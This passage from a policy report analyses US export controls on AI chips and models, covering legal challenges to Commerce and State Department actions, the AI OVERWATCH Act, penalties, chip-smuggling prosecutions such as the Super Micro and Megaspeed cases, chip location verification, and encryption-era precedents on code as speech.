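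Courts can still hear two kinds of claim under both statutes. They will generally hear constitutional claims unless Congress has clearly ruled them out, as the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988). They will also hear claims that an agency acted *ultra vires* (beyond its legal powers), but these are very hard to win. Under *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the challenger must show that the agency went entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute, so an ordinary mistake about what the statute means is not enough.

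Commerce put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. The company argued that ECRA did not allow listings for human rights abuses. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown the clear violation that an *ultra vires* claim requires.

### What Anthropic could have argued

Anthropic cooperated with Commerce rather than sue over the June order. If it had sued, it could not have relied on the APA to argue that officials had misjudged the jailbreak or failed to explain their decision, although those were among its main complaints.

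Anthropic's best *ultra vires* argument would have been that Commerce skipped the public process for identifying emerging technologies, because § 4817 makes that process a specific command rather than a general limit. The claim that answering a prompt is not an export seems right as a reading of the law, but it might have failed under the demanding *ultra vires* standard because a judge could call it a reasonable disagreement over a definition. Commerce could also have relied on its separate rule about military intelligence. If Anthropic had won on § 4817 alone, Commerce could have completed the process and restricted the models again.

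Anthropic could also have claimed that the government denied it due process. HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the government had ordered a company to sell its wind farms, and a federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic said it received only verbal evidence. Commerce could have answered that it had to act immediately and that the talks that ended the controls were, in effect, a hearing after the fact. That argument would have weakened the longer the controls lasted.

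A free speech claim would have depended partly on whether a model's answers count as its developer's speech, which is less obvious than it is for an article a person wrote. Anthropic might have argued instead that the order punished it for its public positions. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, after a dispute over how the military could use its models, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling it out. But the Amazon report gave Commerce another explanation for the order's timing, so Anthropic would have needed evidence from inside the government.

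Under the ITAR, Anthropic's chances in court would have depended largely on how State acted. If State had added frontier models to the Munitions List by regulation, section 38(h) would have blocked any argument that the models did not belong there. Anthropic's claim that State lacked power over a hosted model would also have been weaker, since the ITAR cover services. Its constitutional claims would have been much the same as against Commerce. If State had instead written privately that Fable fell under an existing entry, Anthropic could have argued that this was not a designation in regulations and that a court could review it under the APA. It might then have had a better chance in court against State than against Commerce.

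### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Several members of Congress want to add congressional review of sales, a feature of the arms rules, to Commerce's licensing of AI chips. Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, after President Trump approved H200 sales to China. The committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025) compares the bill directly to Congress's oversight of arms sales. The committee approved the bill on January 21, 2026. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the Senate version.

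In June, Mast (2026) proposed a detailed version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the annual defense bill. If Commerce wanted to license 50,000 H200s for a Chinese internet company, it would have to send the application and proposed license to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking Committees at least 30 days before approving the license. It would also have to certify, with supporting analysis, that the deal had enforceable safeguards against helping China's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking, and would not reduce the supply of chips to American buyers. The notice period would be 60 days for submissions between July 10 and September 7, when Congress takes its summer break.

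Congress could then block the sale with a joint resolution, which the President could veto, as with arms sales. The two committees could not block it alone. Unlike the AECA's rules for arms sales, Mast's text has no special procedure for forcing a vote, so congressional leaders could let the 30 days run out.

Unlike the rules for arms sales, Mast's text has no emergency exception and no dollar threshold, so a license for a single server would require notice. It applies to China, Russia and a few other countries of concern, whereas most of the arms sales that Congress reviews are to friendly governments.

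The certifications might restrict sales more than the threat of a resolution. One requires Commerce to certify that the license will not "adversely impact" America's lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power. Any large shipment to China would increase China's total, so an official could probably sign this only by reading "adversely impact" generously.

The text sorts chips into two groups. "Covered" chips can go to China with a license and notice to Congress, while Commerce must refuse every license for "restricted" chips. A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 21. The H200 is below the 21,000 TPP limit and narrowly below the density limit, but Nvidia's faster B200 is restricted. The limits are much lower for chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, so Nvidia could not design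 a new chip with the H200's speed and sell it to China.

The covered group also includes data center GPUs with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second. This would apply to Nvidia's H20, which falls just under Commerce's existing limits on computing speed but has a bandwidth of about 4,000.

Mast's amendment would cancel existing licenses for covered chips going to companies in the countries of concern. Commerce would have to refuse all new licenses until 14 days after it sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so Commerce could extend the ban by delaying the strategy.

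The amendment would loosen some controls on exports to other countries. "Trusted" American companies could send chips they own to their own data centers without certain licenses, except in Macau, Hong Kong and D:5 countries. To qualify, a company would have to meet security standards, check its customers and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Investors based in countries of concern could own no more than 10 percent of the company.

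None of this would put chips on the Munitions List, so chip companies would not have to register with State, and the ITAR's see-through rule would not apply to their products. The companies would not gain much access to the courts either, because the amendment adds the new section to the part of ECRA that the APA exemption covers.

### Where the bill stands

The act is now part of the negotiated defense bill for fiscal year 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on December 8, 2026. The bill draws on a version the committee approved in June and one the House passed in July. The House could vote on the negotiated text within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The bill would then need the Senate's approval and the President's signature. Congress has passed a defense bill every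 year for more than half a century, so the act is much more likely to become law than it would have been alone.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, to China for 18 months. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Congress would have 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.

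McGuire also said that Commerce would have to require licenses for remote access to AI chips. If the final law clearly includes this requirement, Commerce would have firmer authority over rentals than it had when it wrote its November rule. The defense bill also includes the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

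### The arguments over congressional review

Supporters say that chips which could strengthen China's military deserve the same scrutiny as weapons. In remarks published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), Mast called advanced chips the "keystone" of America's position in the AI race. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a think tank that favors tough policies toward China, describes the bill as applying the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. That is broadly right, but the process was originally stronger because Congress could stop some sales with a resolution that the President could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled such resolutions unconstitutional in 1983.

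Recent events help the supporters' case. Commerce changed its H200 policy without a vote, and the head of BIS reportedly pressed his staff to approve licenses faster. Because court review is so limited, Congress is one of the few bodies outside the administration that could catch a careless approval. With mandatory notice, two committees would at least learn who was buying the chips and on what conditions.

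Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress should keep chip controls out of the defense bill because they would harm the American industry. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, also pushed back against the act in January, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that the Chinese government has called the planned measures a threat to global supply chains.

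Buyers often order chips many months ahead, so a month's wait matters less than critics may suggest. Uncertainty is a bigger problem, because a Chinese company that can't tell whether Congress will block its order has more reason to buy from Huawei. Each order Huawei gains this way gives it more money to improve its chips. Supporters can reply that the Chinese government already wants its companies to buy domestic chips and has held back H200s that the US government had approved.

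Much of the dispute is about whether selling American chips to China slows the growth of China's own chip industry. The strategy ordered by Mast's amendment must assess whether China would cut back its domestic efforts if its companies could buy American chips. If it would, some sales might preserve American influence over Chinese AI; otherwise, each sale adds to China's computing power while it builds its own industry.

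## Investigation, penalties and smuggling cases

Congress can review a chip license only if someone applies for one, which smugglers don't do. By November 17, 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to the Justice Department's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE ON MEGASPEED* (2026). The best-documented of these cases are based on the Commerce rules. The arms rules sound tougher, which raises the question of whether they would catch more people or punish them more heavily.

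### What the government has to prove

Civil liability is generally strict under both the EAR and the ITAR. A federal appeals court accepted this for Commerce's controls in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). If a distributor in Texas sells a server with eight H200s to a hospital group in Munich, and a clerk mistakenly sends it to the group's supplier in Shanghai, the distributor has made an unlicensed export to China. Its good intentions are not a defense, though they may reduce the penalty.

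Some civil violations of the EAR depend on what the exporter knew. One is selling or shipping an item with "knowledge", which the EAR defines broadly, that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. If a buyer turns down installation, pays through an unrelated company and asks for delivery to a freight forwarder's warehouse, the distributor can't protect itself by not asking why.

To win a criminal conviction under either system, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted willfully, which generally means he knew his conduct was unlawful. He doesn't have to know the chip's classification code, but courts have differed over how much he must know about the license requirement. In *Pulungan*, the riflescope case, the appeals court reversed the conviction because prosecutors had not shown that the defendant knew he needed a license.

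Willfulness is often the hardest element to prove when an engineer has emailed a drawing to a colleague, but it is easier to prove when someone has removed the labels from a server.

### Maximum penalties

The two statutes have almost the same maximum penalties for large shipments. The civil amounts in the table are the inflation-adjusted figures from January 2025.

| | ECRA (Commerce) | AECA (State) |
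|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty per violation | $374,474 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater | $1,271,078 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater |
| Criminal fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Prison term per violation | 20 years | 20 years |
| Usual time limit for bringing a case | 5 years | 5 years |

The fixed civil amounts matter mostly for low-priced items. The maximum civil penalty for a $250,000 server is $500,000 under ECRA and $1,271,078 under the AECA, while for a $10 million shipment it is $20 million under both. In criminal cases, another federal law lets judges fine a defendant up to twice the gain or loss from the crime, so a company that made $100 million from smuggling could be fined far more than $1 million.

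When asked about foreign data centers on November 20, President Trump promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that let China take the computing power, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). He gave no details. Congress sets the maximum fines and prison terms, so the administration can't raise them on its own, but it can bring more cases and seek harsher penalties in each.

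The five-year limit can leave investigators little time when they need records from several countries. In 2024 Congress doubled the limit to ten years for violations of IEEPA, the emergency powers law behind most sanctions, but kept it at five years for ECRA and the AECA. Prosecutors therefore generally have until May 2030 to bring charges under those two laws over a shipment in May 2025.

### Losing access to American goods

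Losing the right to export can be worse for an exporter than a fine. BIS can issue a denial order, which bars a person or company from taking part in transactions subject to the EAR and bars others from supplying them. After a conviction, the order can last up to ten years from the conviction date. BIS can also issue a temporary order without a hearing to prevent an imminent violation. This order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it.

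State's equivalent is debarment. State normally debars people for at least three years after an AECA conviction, and they don't get their privileges back until it approves their reinstatement. It can also debar a company without a conviction, though it rarely does this to large defense contractors, which the US military depends on.

An interagency committee that includes BIS can add a foreign company to the Entity List by majority vote, without proving a crime, if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted or may act against US national security or foreign policy interests. Removal requires a unanimous vote. A listing can cut off a suspected smuggler long before a trial, or when the suspects live in a country that won't extradite them.

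### Who investigates

BIS has its own special agents, who can conduct searches and make arrests. DDTC has staff for civil compliance cases but no criminal agents, so it relies on the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and the Defense Department's investigators. The Justice Department prosecutes crimes under both statutes, usually through a local U.S. attorney's office and the department's export control section in Washington.

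BIS is small for the job of enforcing export controls. Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 employees, many of whom process licenses or write rules, and about a dozen export control officers abroad, with only one covering all of Southeast Asia. In a typical year BIS completes more than 1,000 end-use checks, in which officials visit a buyer to see whether it exists and still has the goods. The State Department's own program of checks, Blue Lantern, usually handles a few hundred cases a year.

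Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, compares BIS's funding with the value of smuggled chips. In the largest case so far, prosecutors allege that one Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion of servers in two years, more than ten times BIS's 2026 budget.

### The dummy servers

The Southern District of New York brought that case in March 2026. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of an American server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), an AFP story in The Korea Times, identifies the server maker as Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

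According to the indictment, the scheme worked like this:

1. Liaw and Chang told executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers containing restricted GPUs, supposedly for the company's own use.
2. The manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, then on to the buyer in Southeast Asia.
3. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.
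4. The defendants and the buyer's executives gave the manufacturer false documents showing the Southeast Asian company as the end user.

At least $510 million of servers allegedly reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Prosecutors say nobody had a license.

To get through inspections, the conspirators allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummies, nonworking physical copies of the servers. The manufacturer's compliance staff audited one warehouse in August 2025. Before a later visit by Commerce officials, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker removing labels and serial numbers with a hair dryer and sticking them on dummies.

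Each of the three faced one count of conspiring to violate ECRA, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and two other conspiracy counts, which carry up to five years each. A broker in the case later pleaded guilty, while the company's co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, to the case. They say he used his companies to hide that his orders were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, the Singaporean data center company. One of his firms allegedly develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. The Korea Times reports that Liaw is awaiting trial and that Chang and Shao are at large. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) lists the same three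 counts against Shao, Liaw and Chang. These are still allegations, except for what the broker admitted.

The use of dummies suggests that BIS's problem was partly its inspection method. A good copy could well fool an inspector who counts boxes and compares serial numbers with a list. Switching on a few servers at random would have exposed the dummies, but that takes time, technical staff and the buyer's cooperation.

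### A conviction in Texas and charges elsewhere

The clearest result so far came in Texas. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. He faced up to ten years in prison.

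Court documents described by The Wire China show how one order worked. On January 15, 2025, a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 Nvidia baseboards, the circuit boards that each hold eight GPUs. The order came to 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, at an average price of about $23,000 per chip. Their combined processing performance would have been:

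2,400 × 15,832 = 37,996,800 TPP

That is more than three times the computing power that a foreign data center can now rent to Chinese companies without a license. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, starting with 32 baseboards.

The government announced the case on December 8, 2025, the day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. The shipments were still illegal because Hsu had no license. Nvidia also needs a license under the January 2026 policy, and must meet conditions that a smuggler avoids. A defendant might argue that it is unfair to face prison for exporting a chip that Nvidia could soon sell, and the timing may affect a judge's view of how dangerous the shipments were.

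The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a Florida case in which prosecutors charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals in November 2025. An Alabama hardware distributor allegedly bought Nvidia A100s, H100s and H200s, along with ten HPE supercomputers, and sold them to Janford Realtor, a Tampa company. The goods were meant to reach China through other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* puts the total value at about $3.89 million and the possible sentences at up to 200 years. Such totals add up the maximum sentence for every count, and actual sentences are much shorter.

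The most recent large arrest was in California, where federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, on October 1, 2026. He faces three counts over more than $300 million of servers, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors say Lui sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork, reports Uko (2026) in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026) dates the alleged unlicensed shipments to 2023 and 2024, which would put the arrest about two years after the last of them.

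Several of these cases involve a weakness in the rules that BIS tried to fix in November 2026. When the shipments took place, an ordinary buyer in Malaysia or Thailand generally needed no license for advanced chips, so no official had to review the sale beforehand. A false statement about the end user was enough to get the goods out. Sellers sometimes catch these false statements themselves. In another 2026 case, three people allegedly tried to send servers to China through a Thai company. Nvidia said its own checks had stopped them from getting GPUs from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

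### The Megaspeed inquiry

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity. According to the Justice Department, Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

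Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). The company says Alice Huang left in August 2025. Prosecutors named Megaspeed in the December indictment as a customer of the alleged scheme but did not charge it.

The inquiry became a political problem in November 2026, when The New York Times reported on Nvidia's contacts with the investigators. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) sets out the main allegations, most of which come from unnamed officials. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel allegedly emailed BIS staff to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had allowed Nvidia to contact them about the case. The staff declined to meet. Hours after they forwarded the emails, Kessler told them to handle the matter "strictly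 by the book". Later that year, Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

The public evidence does not show that Nvidia stopped or weakened the investigation. Investigators had asked the company for records, so some contact with its lawyer was to be expected, and civil investigators often step back when prosecutors take over. Kessler's reported reply also counts in Commerce's favor. The more troubling allegation is that a company whose sales were being investigated tried to reach the investigators through the head of their agency.

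Congress had a further reason to ask questions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with Alice Huang (they are not related), and US intelligence officials had flagged her as a possible Chinese spy, as Gooding (2026), in *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows*, recounts. Beijing denies the spying allegation, and the Justice Department had not said by mid-November whether she worked for Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang resigned in November, was later reinstated, and appeared before a Senate committee on December 3. His testimony suggested that he had known little about the possible security risk.

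Republicans and Democrats have asked somewhat different questions. On November 12, three Republican House chairmen asked for a second time that Huang, Kessler and Nvidia's general counsel appear, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed* says a fourth chairman, Brett Guthrie, asked for briefings on Nvidia's security controls. House Democrats focused on whether Nvidia had influenced the Megaspeed investigation. They raised this with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a November 19 letter, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). They gave him until December 1 to produce records.

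Commerce had still not put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026), and the reason is unclear. A listing requires only reasonable cause, which Commerce might well have had by mid-2025. Megaspeed knew about the investigation once agents had interviewed its chief executive, so after that officials had no need to hold back to avoid alerting it, as they sometimes do with suspects. They may have worried about exposing evidence or disrupting the criminal case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent left the matter to Lutnick's department, saying that "Commerce has the pen".

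### Applied Materials and RTX

Smuggling prosecutions are a small part of enforcement. Most large penalties come from settlements with established companies, which have more money and more to lose. For example, Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, reached a large EAR settlement in February 2026, and the aerospace company RTX reached a large ITAR settlement in August 2024.

| | Applied Materials | RTX |
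|---|---|---|
| Alleged conduct | 56 unlicensed shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in 2021 and 2022, worth about $126 million | 750 violations, including misclassified defense articles and technical data released to foreign employees and suppliers |
| Penalty | About $252 million | $200 million, half of it suspended if RTX spent the money on compliance |
| Required remedies | Audits of its export compliance program | An outside compliance officer, an external audit and other improvements over three years |

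Applied sent its equipment from the United States to a South Korean subsidiary, which completed the work and shipped it to SMIC. Because SMIC was on the Entity List, BIS maintained that the stop in Korea made no difference. The penalty was the maximum, twice the value of the shipments.

RTX's violations were more varied and included some employees carrying laptops with technical data to Russia, Iran and Lebanon. RTX disclosed the violations itself, and State decided not to debar it. At the fixed civil maximum then in force, 750 violations could have cost more than $900 million.

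Applied therefore paid the most the law allowed, while RTX paid less than a quarter of what State could have sought. The two cases show that the ITAR don't automatically produce larger penalties. They don't show that Commerce is tougher in general, because Applied's violations all involved sales to one restricted customer, while many of RTX's involved poor internal controls. State's remedies were more intrusive, since an outside officer working within the company can find problems that a later audit would miss.

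The Justice and Commerce Departments have said that export control penalties rose eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but they didn't explain the comparison. In 2023 the hard drive maker Seagate alone paid BIS $300 million over sales to Huawei, so an eighteen-fold rise in the total would mean at least $5.4 billion in penalties. The departments may have been comparing averages, or shorter periods.

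### Subsidiaries of listed companies

A company on the Entity List can get around the listing by having a subsidiary place its orders. BIS has traditionally treated a subsidiary as a separate company, so an exporter could sell to it unless the subsidiary was also listed or would pass the goods to its parent.

In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own 50 percent or more. Under this rule, usually called the Affiliates Rule, a server reseller in Dubai is restricted if one listed company owns 30 percent of it and another owns 25 percent, because their combined stake is 55 percent. The rule also covers ownership through a chain of companies.

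China objected strongly, and BIS suspended the rule on November 10, 2025 as part of a trade truce. The suspension was due to end a year later, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it through January 10, 2027, after which the rule will return unless BIS acts again. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the same truce.

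The suspension matters less for the most advanced chips, because a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, already needs a license for an H200 based on where its parent is headquartered. The rule would matter more for less powerful chips and ordinary server parts, or when the listed parent is somewhere like Dubai. It would also make exporters research who owns their customers, which can be slow and expensive when the owners use shell companies. Supporters would reply that BIS can't keep up by listing new subsidiaries one at a time.

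The rule also wouldn't cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in the United States, because it applies to foreign companies. Sending servers from Texas to a Chinese-owned company in California is not an export. In a November 12 letter reported by EconoTimes, senators urged Commerce to deal with such subsidiaries, along with smuggling and remote access.

### Whether the ITAR would catch more smugglers

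If the State Department had put advanced AI servers on the Munitions List in 2023, before the alleged Super Micro scheme began, some parts of the case would have changed much more than others.

**Detection.** The manufacturer would have needed State's approval for each sale to the Southeast Asian company, so officials would have examined the buyer before it received anything. Some orders might also have been large enough to require notice to Congress. A little-known company ordering billions of dollars of servers might have had trouble showing that it had the data centers to run them. This is the best argument for moving the servers to the arms rules. However, Commerce can require the same license under its own rules, and in November 2026 it did so for five countries. The arms rules would also require approval for servers going to hospitals in Germany and banks in Japan, leaving officials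 less time for suspicious buyers. After delivery, State would probably have made fewer visits than BIS, and its inspectors would have seen the same dummy servers.

Under the ITAR, prosecutors would still have had to prove willfulness. The false documents and the film of the hair dryer would have been equally useful under either statute. If State had licensed the sale based on false statements, prosecutors would also have had to trace where the servers went next or prove that the statements were lies, as they do now.

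The maximum prison sentence is 20 years under both ECRA and the AECA. The federal sentencing guidelines also set the same base offense level, 26, for evading national security controls and for most arms export crimes. For someone with no criminal record, the recommended range at that level is 63 to 78 months before the judge adjusts for other factors. Moving chips to the Munitions List would probably not have lengthened the sentences much, if at all.

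**Allied cooperation.** An American listing does not change the law in Singapore, Malaysia or Taiwan. Their governments would still regard an Nvidia server as a commercial product unless they changed their own lists, and a country generally extradites people only for acts it also considers crimes. Some already use other laws, as Singapore did in February 2025 when it charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment.

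The Megaspeed case suggests that limited evidence sharing between governments is a more basic obstacle. Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. Sharing evidence sooner would probably have helped that investigation more than moving a chip from one US control list to another.

For this kind of smuggling, the ITAR's main advantage is an earlier look at the buyer, which Commerce can already get by requiring a license. More inspectors with better ways to check what they see would deal more directly with a warehouse full of fakes.

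### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, part of the pending defense bill, is intended to automate some of those checks. As introduced in May 2025, it would have given companies 180 days after enactment to equip advanced chips with location verification before exporting them. Companies would also have had to tell BIS if they learned that their chips had gone to an unauthorized location or that someone had tampered with the verification mechanism.

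One method is to time a signal. A trusted computer in Singapore sends a message to a chip that is supposed to be in nearby Johor. The chip signs the message with a secret key built into it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the whole exchange takes 3 milliseconds, the chip's greatest possible distance is:

(3 ÷ 2) × 200 = 300 kilometers

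The nearest part of China is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A faster reply therefore shows the chip is not in China. A slower one proves less, because an overloaded network can delay a reply from a nearby chip.

This would have made the alleged Super Micro scheme much harder. A dummy server has no working chip to sign the message, and the real servers in China could not have answered quickly enough. If 1,900 of 2,000 servers stopped answering, BIS would know which warehouse to visit first, which would help because it has so few officers abroad.

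A smuggler could keep the chips offline, and some legitimate customers do that too for security. A skilled team might extract a chip's secret key and use it to answer location checks from a computer in Johor, though it would have to repeat the work for every chip. The requirement would also do little about chips already in China. Nvidia has developed location software for its newer chips, so the basic technique seems practical, but buyers can decline to use it.

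Nvidia has objected to any mechanism that lets a government disable its products remotely. Verifying a chip's location does not require such a mechanism, but foreign customers may struggle to confirm that a chip lacks one. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about possible back doors in the H20, and customers elsewhere might have similar worries. Congress could reduce the concern by requiring only the timed reply and letting outside experts inspect the software that produces it.

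## What happened to encryption, satellites and gun files when they changed lists

Moving AI chips or models to the Munitions List might do little to catch smugglers, but it could have large effects on sales, research and free speech. The government has moved encryption, commercial satellites and files for 3D-printed guns between that list and the Commerce Department's. Each move gives some evidence of what changing lists does, though none closely matches AI.

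### Encryption

For decades strong encryption was on the Munitions List because its main users were armies and spies. By the mid-1990s, banks, web browsers and email programs needed it too. In late 1996 President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption to Commerce by executive order. The order said the government controlled encryption software for what it does, not for any information it might convey, a distinction that became central in court.

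Moving encryption from the State Department's list to Commerce's changed little by itself. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit appeals ruling, describes how the new Commerce rules treated encryption more strictly than other software. Exporters could not use the usual exceptions for software that was publicly available, that foreigners already sold, or that made up a small share of a foreign product. Posting an encryption program online counted as an export unless the publisher took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it. A programmer could send encryption source code abroad without a license in a printed book, but not on a floppy disk.

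Commerce loosened the rules substantially in January 2000. Companies could then sell most encryption products, however strong, to ordinary customers in most countries after a single government review. Programmers could post open source code if they told the government where it was. The lawsuits probably helped, as did pressure from Congress, where more than 250 House members had cosponsored a bill to relax the controls.

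Until then, American companies often made a weaker version of their software for export. Netscape's browser used 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the domestic version had about 3 × 10^26 times as many. In 1995 a French researcher used about 120 computers to break a message from the export version in eight days. Nvidia's H20 is a similar product, but its reduced computing speed doesn't make its users less secure, as the shorter keys did.

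Foreign companies filled some of the gap. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in June 1999. Estimates of the cost to American companies are much less reliable. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank that also joined a brief in the *Bernstein* case, forecast that the economy would lose $35 billion to $96 billion over five years.

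Weak encryption built to comply with the export rules stayed in use after those rules ended. In 2015, security researchers found that roughly a quarter of secure web servers still accepted export-grade keys, which let attackers trick some modern browsers into using them. Hardly anyone in 1996 would have counted this among the harms of export controls.

### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it. State said he needed one for the source code, the instructions in English and an academic paper about the method. It dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued.

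In December 1996, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that the ITAR's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. By then the government was moving encryption to Commerce, so Bernstein added Commerce to his lawsuit. The court struck down the new rules as unconstitutional too, partly because they treated encryption differently from other software.

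The Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. Its reasoning had two steps:

1. Source code is expression when cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. People write it to be read, and a computer can't run it until another program has translated it into object code.
2. The licensing system lacked the safeguards that the Constitution requires of a prior restraint. Officials could refuse a license on vague national security grounds. They had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the President, but the President had no deadline, and a disappointed applicant could not go to court.

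The majority rejected the argument that code loses protection because it also performs a function. But it said much software is not expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used code to express ideas, but thought most people who export encryption code want to encrypt messages rather than discuss mathematics.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Commerce told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook, but an electronic copy would need a license if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A court considers what the code does at a later stage, when it decides whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict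 it. The government must show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". The judges sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met this standard, because Commerce had just loosened them.

*Junger* is now the stronger precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion to rehear the case with more judges, who never ruled on the merits. Lawyers still cite the withdrawn opinion for its reasoning, but it is not binding.

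### Whether model weights are speech

If applied strictly, the reasoning in *Bernstein* protects a model's training code much better than its weights. An engineer can read the training code and learn how the method works. Nobody can read the weights that way, so they are more like object code.

Rozenshtein (2024) concludes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that model weights are generally not speech. He uses an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr to answer the argument that sharing weights is the best way to teach people about a model. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If it did, nearly every object and action would count as speech.

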